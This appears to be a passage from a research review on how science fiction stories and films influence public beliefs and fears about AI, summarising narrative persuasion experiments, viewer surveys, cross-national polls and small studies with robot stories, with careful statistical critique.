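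In three of Green and Brock's four experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death. They then estimated how often such stabbings happen and said whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised. The story implies answers to these questions but never argues for them. In the largest of the three experiments, with 274 students, the more absorbed half rated stabbings as more frequent than the less absorbed half did, by about 0.3 standard deviations. People who already think the world is violent may find the story more gripping, which could also explain the difference. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption.

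In their fourth experiment, Green and Brock varied readers' absorption directly. The story was about a boy and his dog, starving on an iceberg, who each refuse to kill the other and are both saved. Some students read it normally, while others had to look for words too hard for a nine-year-old, which made them less absorbed. On a seven-point index of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, students who had not read the story averaged 4.50, those who looked for hard words 4.65, and those who read normally 4.86. Normal reading moved beliefs by about 0.65 standard deviations, and looking for hard words reduced that effect by more than half. But the students who looked for hard words also took in slightly less of the story, and when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a comprehension test, the difference in beliefs between the two groups of readers was no longer statistically significant.

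Telling students that a story was a news report, a work of fiction or somebody's dream made no consistent difference to how absorbed they became or what they believed. Many students in the first three experiments forgot which label they had seen, but the result was the same in the fourth, where they had to confirm the label before reading. Knowing that Skynet is fictional may therefore do little to stop the Terminator films from influencing what viewers believe.

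### Fewer objections

Absorbed readers may have little attention left for objections and little wish to interrupt the story to raise them. In Green and Brock's second experiment, 69 students circled every passage that seemed false to them. The more absorbed half circled about four passages each, and the rest circled more than ten. The influence could also run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing passages that seem false will struggle to become absorbed.

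In 2008 the communication researcher Emily Moyer-Gusé extended the idea to other kinds of resistance. For example, people resent being told what to think, but a film may not seem to be telling them anything. *Narrative Transportation*, a 2024 review by Green and Appel, reports that a 2020 meta-analysis by Ratcliff and Sun supports her theory. The meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, found that stories provoked less resistance than plain messages, even when the stories' persuasive purpose was obvious.

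Green and Appel also cite work by Krause and Rucker suggesting that people pay less attention to arguments when a story contains them. A story may therefore make a weak argument more persuasive but a strong one less so. If so, a campaigner with a good argument about AI risk might do better to state it without a story.

### Taking a character's side

In 2001, Jonathan Cohen described identification as a process in which viewers temporarily lose awareness of themselves and share a character's feelings and point of view. Its effect depends on which character they identify with. In a 2015 experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which Green and Appel summarise, participants read about two people who disagreed over political demonstrations on an Israeli campus. Participants became more moderate if they identified with the character they disagreed with, and more extreme if they identified with the one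 on their own side.

*Ex Machina* could divide an audience in a similar way. Viewers who side with Caleb see a charming machine deceive and abandon him, while viewers who side with Ava see a prisoner escape. The film might make some people more wary of intelligent machines and others more sympathetic to them. If so, an experiment that reported only the average would find almost no effect.

### Scenes that come easily to mind

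A vivid scene may make an event seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found that people who had imagined an event happening to them, such as being arrested, later thought it more likely to happen than did people who had not imagined it. The usual explanation is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's argument that people judge likelihood partly by how easily examples come to mind. Most people have no experience of a machine seizing power, so a film may supply their only example.

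Detail makes a scene easier to picture, but it also makes the exact sequence of events less likely. Suppose a film's plot needs five things to go wrong in turn, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has happened. The whole sequence has a chance of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Viewers who judge by how well the scenes fit together will probably guess much higher. This does not mean they overestimate the overall risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe could also happen in ways the film never shows.

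### Repetition over years

In the 1970s, George Gerbner and his colleagues developed cultivation theory, which concerns long exposure to stories rather than the effect of a single one. They studied television and found that the heaviest viewers tended to overestimate how common violence was. Later researchers pointed out that viewers learn different things from different genres, and began to study genres separately. Green and Appel cite a 2008 study in which Markus Appel found that people who watched more non-fiction saw the world as more dangerous. People who watched more crime fiction and other entertainment were more likely to believe that the world is just, perhaps because fictional criminals usually get caught.

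Cultivation, the gradual effect of television viewing on people's beliefs about the world, may work partly by making examples easy to recall. L. J. Shrum found that the effect shrinks when people have to think carefully before answering, as one would expect if television mainly supplies the examples that come to mind first. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, though, and heavy viewers may be more fearful because frightened people stay at home and watch more television.

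Science fiction is a difficult case for the theory because the genre has no single message about machines. AI is the villain in only about half of the films that feature it. Long exposure to such films could make people afraid of AI, make them enthusiastic about it, or persuade them that very capable machines are coming.

### What readers leave in the story

Readers do not believe everything in a story. Gerrig and Deborah Prentice, in *The Representation of Fictional Information* (1991), gave readers short stories containing made-up facts. These facts influenced readers' judgements about the real world, but readers still stored them partly as belonging to the story. People also take general claims from fiction more readily than details of its setting. For example, a viewer of *The Terminator* could conclude that nobody should let a computer control nuclear weapons, without believing in time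 travel.

How realistic a story is may also affect what readers take from it. *Amazing Stories* (Horton, Rapp and colleagues, 2014) placed true and false statements in realistic or unrealistic stories, then tested readers' general knowledge. Readers used less of the false information when it came from an unrealistic story. *Effects on Misinformation* (Blair, 2015) did not find this effect of plausibility, so it is uncertain. If the effect is real, *Ex Machina*, the more realistic film, should mislead people about AI more easily than *The Terminator* does. Old films about capable machines may also become more misleading as such machines become familiar and the films seem less fantastic.

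Warnings do not help much. In one experiment that Green and Appel describe, readers who knew a story might contain errors still picked up false facts from it, such as St Petersburg being the capital of Russia. According to The Conversation, David Rapp, one of the researchers behind *Amazing Stories*, recommends marking each statement as true or false while reading. This works only for claims that readers can check, which excludes the prediction that AI will destroy humanity.

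The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger found that audiences treat films as fiction. Bartsch describes learning from fiction as a mixture of trust and vigilance, in which people accept some of what they see and check the rest. This is compatible with Green and Brock's results on labels, because people can know that a film is fiction and still think of its scenes when a pollster asks about AI.

### How large the effects are

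*Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) examines 17 meta-analyses of research on narrative persuasion published between 1997 and 2023. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) reported a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, and 0.19 for attitudes. With two groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to differences of about 0.35 and 0.39 standard deviations (calculated as 2r/√(1 − r²)).

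*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) covered radio, television and film. It separated comparisons between a story and no message from comparisons between a story and a plain message. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) included only experiments that compared a story with a plain message and measured opinions twice.

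| Meta-analysis | What the story was compared with | Advantage of the story (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | No story | Beliefs 0.35, attitudes 0.39 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message, or an unrelated one | Beliefs 0.32, attitudes 0.28, behaviour 0.21 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Plain message with the same information | Attitudes 0.44 (not significant) |
| Oschatz and Marker | Plain message, measured at once | Beliefs 0.02 (not significant), attitudes 0.17 |
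| Oschatz and Marker | Plain message, measured later | Beliefs 0.11 (not significant), attitudes 0.19 |

Compared with no story at all, stories typically shift opinions by a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. Films and programmes made purely to entertain had about the same effect as those made to educate (0.24 against 0.23), so the finding is relevant to Hollywood films about AI. But Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in laboratories and only 0.11 in field experiments, and the margin of error on the field figure includes zero. The field figure is probably the better guide to how a film affects its audience, because people in those experiments met the story in conditions closer to ordinary life.

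The advantage of stories over plain argument is much smaller. The 0.44 in the table comes from so few studies that the true figure could lie between −0.54 and 1.43. In health communication, *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (2015) found a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 SD, and no significant effect for printed stories.

The evidence that stories persuade is weakest for beliefs, and a view about how likely a machine catastrophe is would count as a belief. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had no significant advantage in changing beliefs. Zebregs and colleagues, in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* (2015), found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had a greater effect on intentions. Environmental messages may be an exception, since Choi, Chen and Guo (2025),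 in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories significantly raised people's perception of risk. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be the size of their audience, since millions of people will pay to see a film and very few will pay to hear a lecture.

Researchers disagree about how long the effects last. In 2007 Appel and Tobias Richter found that false statements in a story were more persuasive two weeks later than immediately after reading, perhaps because people remembered the statements but forgot where they had read them. Oschatz and Marker looked for such growth across 14 studies. The overall advantage of stories over plain messages barely changed, from 0.14 SD at first to 0.16 SD later. They also found that the advantage shrank by 0.002 SD for each day of delay, which they treat as close to zero. But over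 two months this would add up to 0.12 SD, most of the original advantage. Rahmani and colleagues report that effects declined in almost all the studies that measured them both soon after the story and much later.

### Feeling close to a risk and supporting a policy

A story can make a danger feel real without changing what people want the government to do about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured these two effects separately. Their program asks people about their circumstances, writes the opening of a story in which an event disrupts their lives, and suggests short continuations as they write the rest. The researchers randomly assigned people to use the program, read a ready-made story on the same subject, or use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

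The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. Participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Afterwards, participants said how relevant and imaginable the problem seemed to them, which the researchers call psychological closeness, and what they thought of policies to deal with it.

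| Effect of co-writing (SD) | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading the vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading the vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Co-writing made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but compared with reading the vignette, it moved policy attitudes more than three times as far for satellites as for science funding. Feelings of closeness and policy attitudes differed even more among people who read the science funding vignette, which was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. They felt about 0.44 SD closer to the issue than people who wrote on unrelated subjects (calculated by subtracting the figures in the table), but their support for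 science funding was, if anything, slightly lower.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer views on science funding. The topic had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology predicted people's views on it better. Among participants who knew little about science funding, co-writing moved attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the vignette, while among the rest the effect was close to zero. The explanation is plausible but unproven, partly because the researchers also changed their questions between the experiments, from two items on policy to seven.

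Another reason some participants gave was that they had concentrated on their own predicament and thought less about funding as a policy. Others found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Both problems can arise in stories about AI catastrophe, where the personal drama may have little to do with any law and the scale of the disaster can be hard to believe. The researchers measured everything immediately after the task, so nobody knows whether either effect lasted.

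*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between feelings and policy support. American parents read either a factual report on climate change or an AI-written letter from the year 2050, in some cases written as if from their own child. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to charity. The analysis excluded people who had not read both of the futures they were offered, which left 659 people in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. The letter groups may have lost more of their less interested readers, which would make the groups harder to compare.

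Neither of the As-If Machine experiments was about AI risk, and it is hard to say which of their subjects AI resembles more. Machine uprisings are a familiar idea, but the polls on pausing development suggest that people's views on AI policy are less settled.

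## Do people who consume more science fiction fear AI more?

In most surveys, people who watch a lot of science fiction are no more afraid of AI than people who watch little, or only very slightly more afraid. The difference should be larger if years of stories about machines like Skynet and HAL have frightened audiences. In some of these surveys, the heavier viewers are more enthusiastic about new technology than everyone else.

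### Fear of robots and AI

The most direct evidence of a link comes from the 2015 Chapman Survey of American Fears. In it, 1,541 US adults rated how afraid they were of robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work, from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). Their answers averaged 1.93, and about 26% fell into the two most fearful groups. Those who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid, with a correlation of 0.06.

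The link held after adjustment for sex, age, education, income and employment, but viewing explained only another 0.4% of the variation in fear. If the sample were divided into halves by viewing and, separately, by fear, a correlation of 0.06 would put about 52% of the heavier viewers in the more fearful half, compared with 48% of the lighter viewers. Education was about twice as strongly related to fear as viewing was, and more educated people tended to be less fearful.

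Even this small link is hard to interpret. The viewing question covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies as well as science fiction, so a fan of *Dracula* could have scored as high as a fan of *The Terminator*. Two of the four fears concerned work, and none concerned human extinction. People who feared robots also tended to fear drones (a correlation of 0.36), loneliness (0.25) and unemployment (0.23), which suggests that some respondents were more fearful in general. If anxious people are a little more drawn to frightening films, that alone could produce a correlation of 0.06.

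### Support for AI

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Surveying the same people twice can show whose opinions changed, which a single survey cannot. The study measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, using questions about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it.

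They began by asking what first came to mind at the words "artificial intelligence". Eleven per cent of people mentioned science fiction, most often *The Terminator*. Thirteen per cent mentioned some danger or loss of control, including 56 people (about 3% of the sample) who wrote about the end of the world or a machine takeover. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely than others to mention a film or series, but no more likely to mention danger. People who mentioned science fiction were also no less supportive of AI than people who didn't, so fiction seems to have given these viewers examples of AI without determining their opinion of it.

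How often people watched science fiction did not predict their support in March, or how that support changed by the autumn. It did predict change when combined with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted later support was 2.89 for regular viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who hardly followed such news, the figures were 2.40 and 2.33. By contrast, science fiction fans who regularly talked about technology with friends and family had a lower predicted score (1.77) than fans who never did (2.65), a gap of more than 0.8 standard deviations.

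Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable in 2020, helped fans to dismiss the menacing films, while people kept talking about those films because they are more fun to discuss. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers thought of the second after seeing the result. The two patterns also apply to many of the same people, since anyone who talks constantly about technology probably reads about it too. For someone at the top of the scale on both habits, the published coefficients imply that regular viewing goes with about 0.2 points less support, so the two patterns largely cancel out. Together with a third combination, of news and talk, they explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support.

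In an online survey of 601 Californians in early 2025, people who watched more science fiction were more inclined to think AI would harm agriculture, but no more inclined to think it would harm society. Viewing had no significant relationship with support for using AI on crops, livestock, water or supply chains, or with trust in any of five groups to develop it. With eleven relationships tested, the agriculture result could easily be a fluke.

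### Viewers who find screen AI realistic

How people interpret science fiction may matter more than how often they watch it. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 Americans in the spring of 2020 where they got their information about AI, what they thought AI could do, and whether entertainment portrays it realistically. The sample matched the census on age, education and gender.

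About 19% of respondents selected "take over the world" as something AI can do, and 51% selected "replace human jobs". People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe that it could take jobs or spy on people, but so were people who relied on the news.

Belief that screen AI is realistic was a better predictor. Among those who thought it realistic, 24% said AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who thought it unrealistic. Nader and colleagues treat this difference as statistically significant, but on the counts they publish for the two groups, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The difference over emotional relationships is much more secure. Forty-two per cent of those who found screen AI realistic thought they could feel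 affection for an AI, against 15% of those who did not. (The study's "nearly 4 times more likely" is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the percentages is 2.7.)

Leaving out respondents with no view either way, 83% of those who found screen AI realistic were optimistic about AI's future, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. Those who found it realistic were also less likely to expect AI to take jobs or carry out surveillance. They may have been thinking of a gentler film than *The Terminator*, since 54% of respondents called the AI in the romance *Her* realistic and only 35% said the same of the *Terminator* films. People's views on AI could also affect how realistic they find it on screen, rather than the reverse, because someone who already expects to befriend a machine will find *Her* convincing.

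### Why heavy viewers are often enthusiasts

People who watch more science fiction also tend to be more enthusiastic about technologies that nobody has built. For *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* (2025), Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 US adults in February 2024 about copying human minds into computers and making other planets habitable. Support for mind uploading, measured from 0 to 4, was 0.31 points higher for each step up a four-level scale of science fiction viewing. The difference between the lightest and heaviest viewers was about 0.9 points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. Time spent watching television and films in general had no significant correlation with support.

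Yet the best-known recent screen versions of mind uploading mostly show it as horrible. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, two lovers get a happy digital afterlife, but in others uploaded minds are kept as slaves or tortured with electric shocks. Heavier viewers in this survey still wanted mind uploading more, which suggests that they did not simply absorb the moral of these stories. Even a frightening film may make a technology look exciting and achievable, but heavier viewers were not significantly more likely to think that people would ever develop mind uploading.

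Cultivation researchers distinguish first-order effects, which change people's estimates of facts, such as how common or likely something is, from second-order effects, which change their attitudes. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies both concepts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can match or surpass people across most intellectual work. It describes the cognitive and emotional pathways of news and entertainment as diverging. On this view, asking whether science fiction makes people "fear AI" combines two questions that can have different answers.

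Gene editing is a useful comparison because its fiction is also full of disasters. In a YouGov survey of 1,600 US adults in the winter of 2016–17, people who paid more attention to science fiction thought human gene editing was more likely both to do harm and to do good. On average, they were neither more nor less worried that it "messes with nature" or lets people play God. Liberals were usually less worried about this than conservatives, but the gap was smaller among people who paid a lot of attention to science fiction. Cultivation theorists call such convergence "mainstreaming" and expect it where a medium gives everyone the same picture. There was no similar convergence between religious and non-religious people, or between those who defer to scientists and those who don't.

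A simpler explanation for viewers' enthusiasm is that people who like technology choose to watch films about it. This self-selection can hide a real effect of the films or even make it look reversed. Imagine 100 enthusiasts whose fear of AI would be 3 out of 10 without seeing any films about it, and 100 sceptics whose fear would be 5. Eighty of the enthusiasts watch science fiction films, but only 20 of the sceptics do, and watching raises each viewer's fear by half a point. The viewers then average 3.9 and the non-viewers 4.6. A survey would show that viewers are less afraid than non-viewers, even though watching the films increased every viewer's fear.

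Researchers try to address this by adjusting for other differences between viewers and non-viewers. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for people's earlier support for AI, their politics, their deference to scientists and how much they relied on technology, which is more than most surveys adjust for. They did not measure enthusiasm for technology itself, although following technology news comes close. Brewer and Cuddy doubt that many people have views on mind uploading strong enough to affect what they watch. They are surely right, but a general love of gadgets and space travel could lead someone both to watch *Black Mirror* and to express support for mind uploading in a survey.

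Self-selection could also work the other way if anxious people seek out frightening stories. That could explain why Young and Carpenter found in 2018 that science fiction viewers had more reservations about robots. None of these surveys recorded what people had seen, so someone who watches *Star Trek* every night gets the same score as someone who watches *Terminator* films every night.

### Eight stories about AI in Britain

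Another approach is to ask people which stories they have heard. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), turned the four hopes and four fears that two of them had found in 300 works about intelligent machines into eight one-sentence claims about what AI might do. They put these to an online panel weighted to represent the British public. Of the 1,078 participants, only the 85% who had heard of AI answered the later questions. For each claim, they said whether they had come across it in the media or in conversation, how concerned or excited it made them, and how likely it was to come true.

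| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace them (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
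| Make people prefer AI to human company (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Transform medicine so that people live forever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only two of the eight claims excited more people than they worried. Smarter weapons and a perfect artificial friend, which the researchers had classed as hopes, worried two or three times as many people as they excited.

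Claims that more people had heard also tended to be ones that more people thought likely, with a correlation of 0.82 across the eight rows. The correlation between having heard a claim and being concerned about it was only about 0.03. Alienation, for example, worried as many people as obsolescence did, although far fewer had heard of it. This pattern would make sense if repetition made a future seem more probable but didn't affect whether people liked the prospect. But eight rows are very few, and people may also hear more about claims that are more plausible. "We could live forever" is a much bolder prediction than "computers could do more tasks for us", so it was always likely that fewer people would have heard it and fewer would believe it.

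Differences between groups are also evidence against a simple link between hearing about an uprising and fearing one. In Britain, 48% of men and 39% of women had heard the uprising claim, and the better-educated and better-paid half of the sample was more likely to have heard it. In the Chapman survey, however, American women were more afraid of robots and AI than men were, and less educated people were more afraid than graduates. The surveys covered different countries and years, but the groups most familiar with the story do not appear to be the most frightened.

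When Cave and colleagues asked people to explain AI to a friend, only 14 of the 622 answers referred to fiction, while 25% mentioned robots. Six of the 14 named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*. Films may partly explain the many mentions of robots, since they usually give AI a body, but people may also have been thinking of robots in factories.

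### Do Japan and China fear AI less because of their stories?

An opinion article in Asia Times attributes much of the Western fear of AGI to "cyber science fiction from the 1980s". People often make the reverse argument about Asia, that the Japanese are at ease with intelligent machines because they grew up with the heroic robot boy Atom, known abroad as Astro Boy, while Americans grew up with Skynet.

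Attitudes to AI do differ between countries. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2019 World Risk Poll, 9% of people in China thought AI would mostly harm their country over the next twenty years, compared with 47% in North America. When Ipsos asked in 2022 whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, 78% agreed in China, 42% in Japan and 35% in the United States. In its 2023 survey, 23% of Japanese respondents said such products made them nervous, compared with 63% of Americans.

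Attitudes in these figures differ between Asian countries. Chinese respondents were enthusiastic. Japanese respondents were much less nervous than Americans but only slightly more convinced of the benefits, which looks more like indifference than affection. Older research on robots fits the theory even less well. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported a survey of 467 people in seven countries, about half of them members of online groups for owners and fans of Sony's robot dog Aibo. The Americans had the most positive attitudes to robots, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The sample was not representative of any country's population, but if growing up with Atom had a strong effect, it should have been visible among people who liked robots enough to join these groups.

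The stories differ less between countries than they would have to for the argument to hold. In the 1960s Osamu Tezuka, who created Atom, also drew a volume of his comic *Phoenix* in which computers govern the last human cities, quarrel, and destroy them all in a nuclear war. Chinese audiences have seen plenty of Hollywood films about dangerous machines, and *Terminator Genisys* (2015) earned more in China than in the United States.

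Economic experience is a serious rival explanation. After China, the most positive countries in the 2022 Ipsos survey were Saudi Arabia (76%) and India (71%), neither of which is known for friendly robot stories. People who have seen incomes rise as new technology arrived may expect the same from the next technology. In Japan, where the workforce is shrinking, people may see a machine that does someone's job more as help than as competition. Trust in government could also matter, as could some people's reluctance to criticise a policy their government promotes.

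Part of the gap may come from the surveys. Ipsos uses online panels, and its respondents in China and India are richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. Such people tend to be favourable to AI in the United States too. Japanese respondents often choose the middle of a scale, which would lower the number who call themselves nervous without making them any more enthusiastic. Fiction could still have an influence, but to find it, researchers would have to compare people within the same country who grew up on different stories, and the polls behind these comparisons did not collect that information.

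### Could viewing explain the recent rise in concern?

Pew found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. If opinion follows a normal distribution, that is a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations in eight months.

Even if the whole correlation in the Chapman survey arose because films cause fear, a rise of one standard deviation in everybody's viewing would raise fear by only 0.06 standard deviations. To produce the shift that Pew recorded, viewing would have to rise by about six standard deviations, which is more than the nation's habits could change. This calculation treats fear and concern as interchangeable, but even a correlation several times stronger would require an implausible rise in viewing.

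Other things did change in those months. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and millions of people used a capable AI system for the first time. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, and in May leading researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers covered these events heavily. Brewer and colleagues examined American news stories about AI from 2020 and found that 55% presented it as a means of social progress and 33% as a danger that might get out of control. People who followed technology news that year became more favourable to AI. Following technology news could have had the opposite effect once it was full of warnings.

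The effect of using AI directly is harder to judge. Concern about AI rose as its use spread, even though the groups who had used more AI technology in the 2020 survey by Nader and colleagues were also more optimistic about it. Using a chatbot may reassure people about that chatbot while convincing them that much more powerful systems are on the way.

Old films could still have contributed to the rise in concern without anyone watching more of them. Someone who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 may have given it little thought until a newspaper reported that scientists feared extinction, and then found the warning easy to picture. In that case the news would have caused the change, and the film would have affected how strongly people reacted. The combined patterns of viewing, news and conversation in 2020 make this a reasonable guess, but it does not explain why concern later rose among liberals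 and not among conservatives. Testing it would take a survey that followed the same people's viewing, news reading, use of AI and fears through the change. Brewer and colleagues had a panel that could have done most of this, but their last interviews were in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

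## What do experiments with stories about intelligent machines show?

Surveys of viewing habits cannot settle whether science fiction changes people's views of AI, and researchers have run few experiments with stories about intelligent machines. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, suggest that scientists are reluctant to simulate future technologies because critics can easily question whether the results are valid. People may treat a real robot differently from how they react to an imaginary one.

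Two of the experiments used complete stories about robots, but both experiments were small, and neither story was about the end of humanity. The larger experiments used a label, a few pictures or a news article instead of a story.

### A film about a care robot

In *Robot and Frank* (2012), an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch either this film or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, released the same summer, in which journalists interview the inventor of a time machine. The films had similar lengths and the same IMDb rating, and the students found them equally absorbing. After the researchers excluded people who already knew one of the films or missed the second survey, 29 students remained in the robot group and 27 in the other.

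The students answered three sets of questions on five-point scales: how clear an idea they had of robots that care for elderly people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one. They answered the same questions online about two weeks later.

Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of care robots, by one point immediately after the film and by 0.97 points two weeks later. This difference is large and lasting, but not surprising, because one question was whether students could name several chores a robot could do for an elderly person, and the film shows a robot doing such chores.

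The film had no detectable effect on willingness to use a robot. The robot group scored 0.16 points higher, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. After two weeks the gap was 0.12 points.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an "indirect effect" of 0.30 points on willingness, which they calculated by multiplying three estimates (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79). The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Among the students, each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 more points on how well robots fitted their principles, and each extra point of fit went with 0.79 more points of willingness.

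Only the first of these numbers comes from random assignment. The other two are associations between the survey answers of 56 students, and they could appear even if the film had no influence. A student who already liked robots would probably agree both that using them fit her principles and that she could imagine using one, because the two questions are nearly the same.

The indirect effect is also larger than the film's total effect. If the total is 0.16, with 0.30 coming through clarity and principles and 0.03 directly from the film, then other routes must have lowered willingness by 0.17. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer picture of a robot may put some people off. That is possible, but the sample is so small that the 0.17 could easily be noise.

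### What 56 students can reveal

How much the missing effect on willingness means depends on how large an effect the study could have detected. With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about √(2/*n*) standard deviations (SD). By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to pass that threshold four times out of five, the true effect must be a further 0.84 standard errors away. With 28 people in each group, the smallest effect that the study can reliably detect is

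(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/28) = 2.80 × 0.267 ≈ 0.75 SD,

or 0.76 SD after a small correction for having to estimate the SD from so few people.

Stories on other subjects typically shift opinions by a quarter to a third of a standard deviation (SD). If *Robot and Frank* made students more willing to use robots by 0.3 SD, a study of this size would miss the effect about four times in five. It would miss an effect of 0.67 SD, the largest change in policy attitudes that Ashkinaze and colleagues found (for satellite security), about three times in ten. The published figures for *Robot and Frank* are compatible with anything from a drop in willingness of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds of a point.

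The calculation is also generous because it treats the students' answers as independent. The students watched in groups of 5 to 18, and a lively or bored audience could have affected the answers of everyone in the room.

Appel and colleagues chose their sample size partly because the first session took each student about two hours. They also note that statistical tests tend to detect indirect effects more easily than total ones. But this helps only if the later steps in the chain behind an indirect effect are causal, which the experiment did not test.

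Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 28 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.54 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3 SD, any significant result in the right direction will therefore overstate it by a factor of at least 1.8.

### Meeting a robot after reading about it

This problem probably affects the other experiment with a complete story, reported in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015). Its 75 participants read a short story, a factual leaflet about a robot called Telenoid, or nothing, and then met the robot. Telenoid is puppet-sized and humanlike, and it transmits the voice, expressions and gestures of a distant operator. Participants who had read the story found it less eerie than either of the other groups did.

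The researchers were testing a way to overcome the "uncanny valley". This is the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until a robot is almost but not quite human and suddenly seems creepy. In their analysis, the story worked by making Telenoid seem more human. As with *Robot and Frank*, the experiment randomly assigned who read the story, not how human each reader then found the robot.

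The setting was more realistic than in most studies of persuasion. According to OnFiction's *Science Fiction and Enjoying the Company of Robots* (2015), the experiment took place at the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Austria, and participants judged a robot they had just interacted with. The operator did not know what each person had read, so could not unconsciously treat the story readers more warmly.

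Comparing the story with a leaflet helps to rule out the possibility that any information about Telenoid would have reassured people. But Telenoid was the story's main character, and readers may have warmed to it. Because the experiment used only one story and one leaflet, it cannot separate the effect of narrative form from the appeal of this particular story. If the three groups had 25 people each, only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more could have been statistically significant, so the true effect is probably smaller than the measured one.

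Finding a robot eerie is also different from believing that machines are dangerous. A visitor could find Telenoid charming and still expect a superintelligence to destroy humanity. Appel and colleagues note that a film in which dangerous technology punishes human arrogance might have had a more negative effect than *Robot and Frank*.

### The "killer robots" label

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2018 experiment, summarised in their article for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons, calling them either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". They also asked which of several hit films and series people had seen, and put these questions first for half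 the sample so that killer robots from the cinema would be fresh in their minds.

Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect in the sample as a whole. This is better evidence of a small or absent effect than the result for *Robot and Frank*, because 500 people answered in each order, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. Carpenter earlier found that support for a ban campaign did not change when the question used the campaign's name, which includes the words "killer robots".

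People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter conclude that stories about killer robots affect a subculture of fans and have no measurable effect on everyone else.

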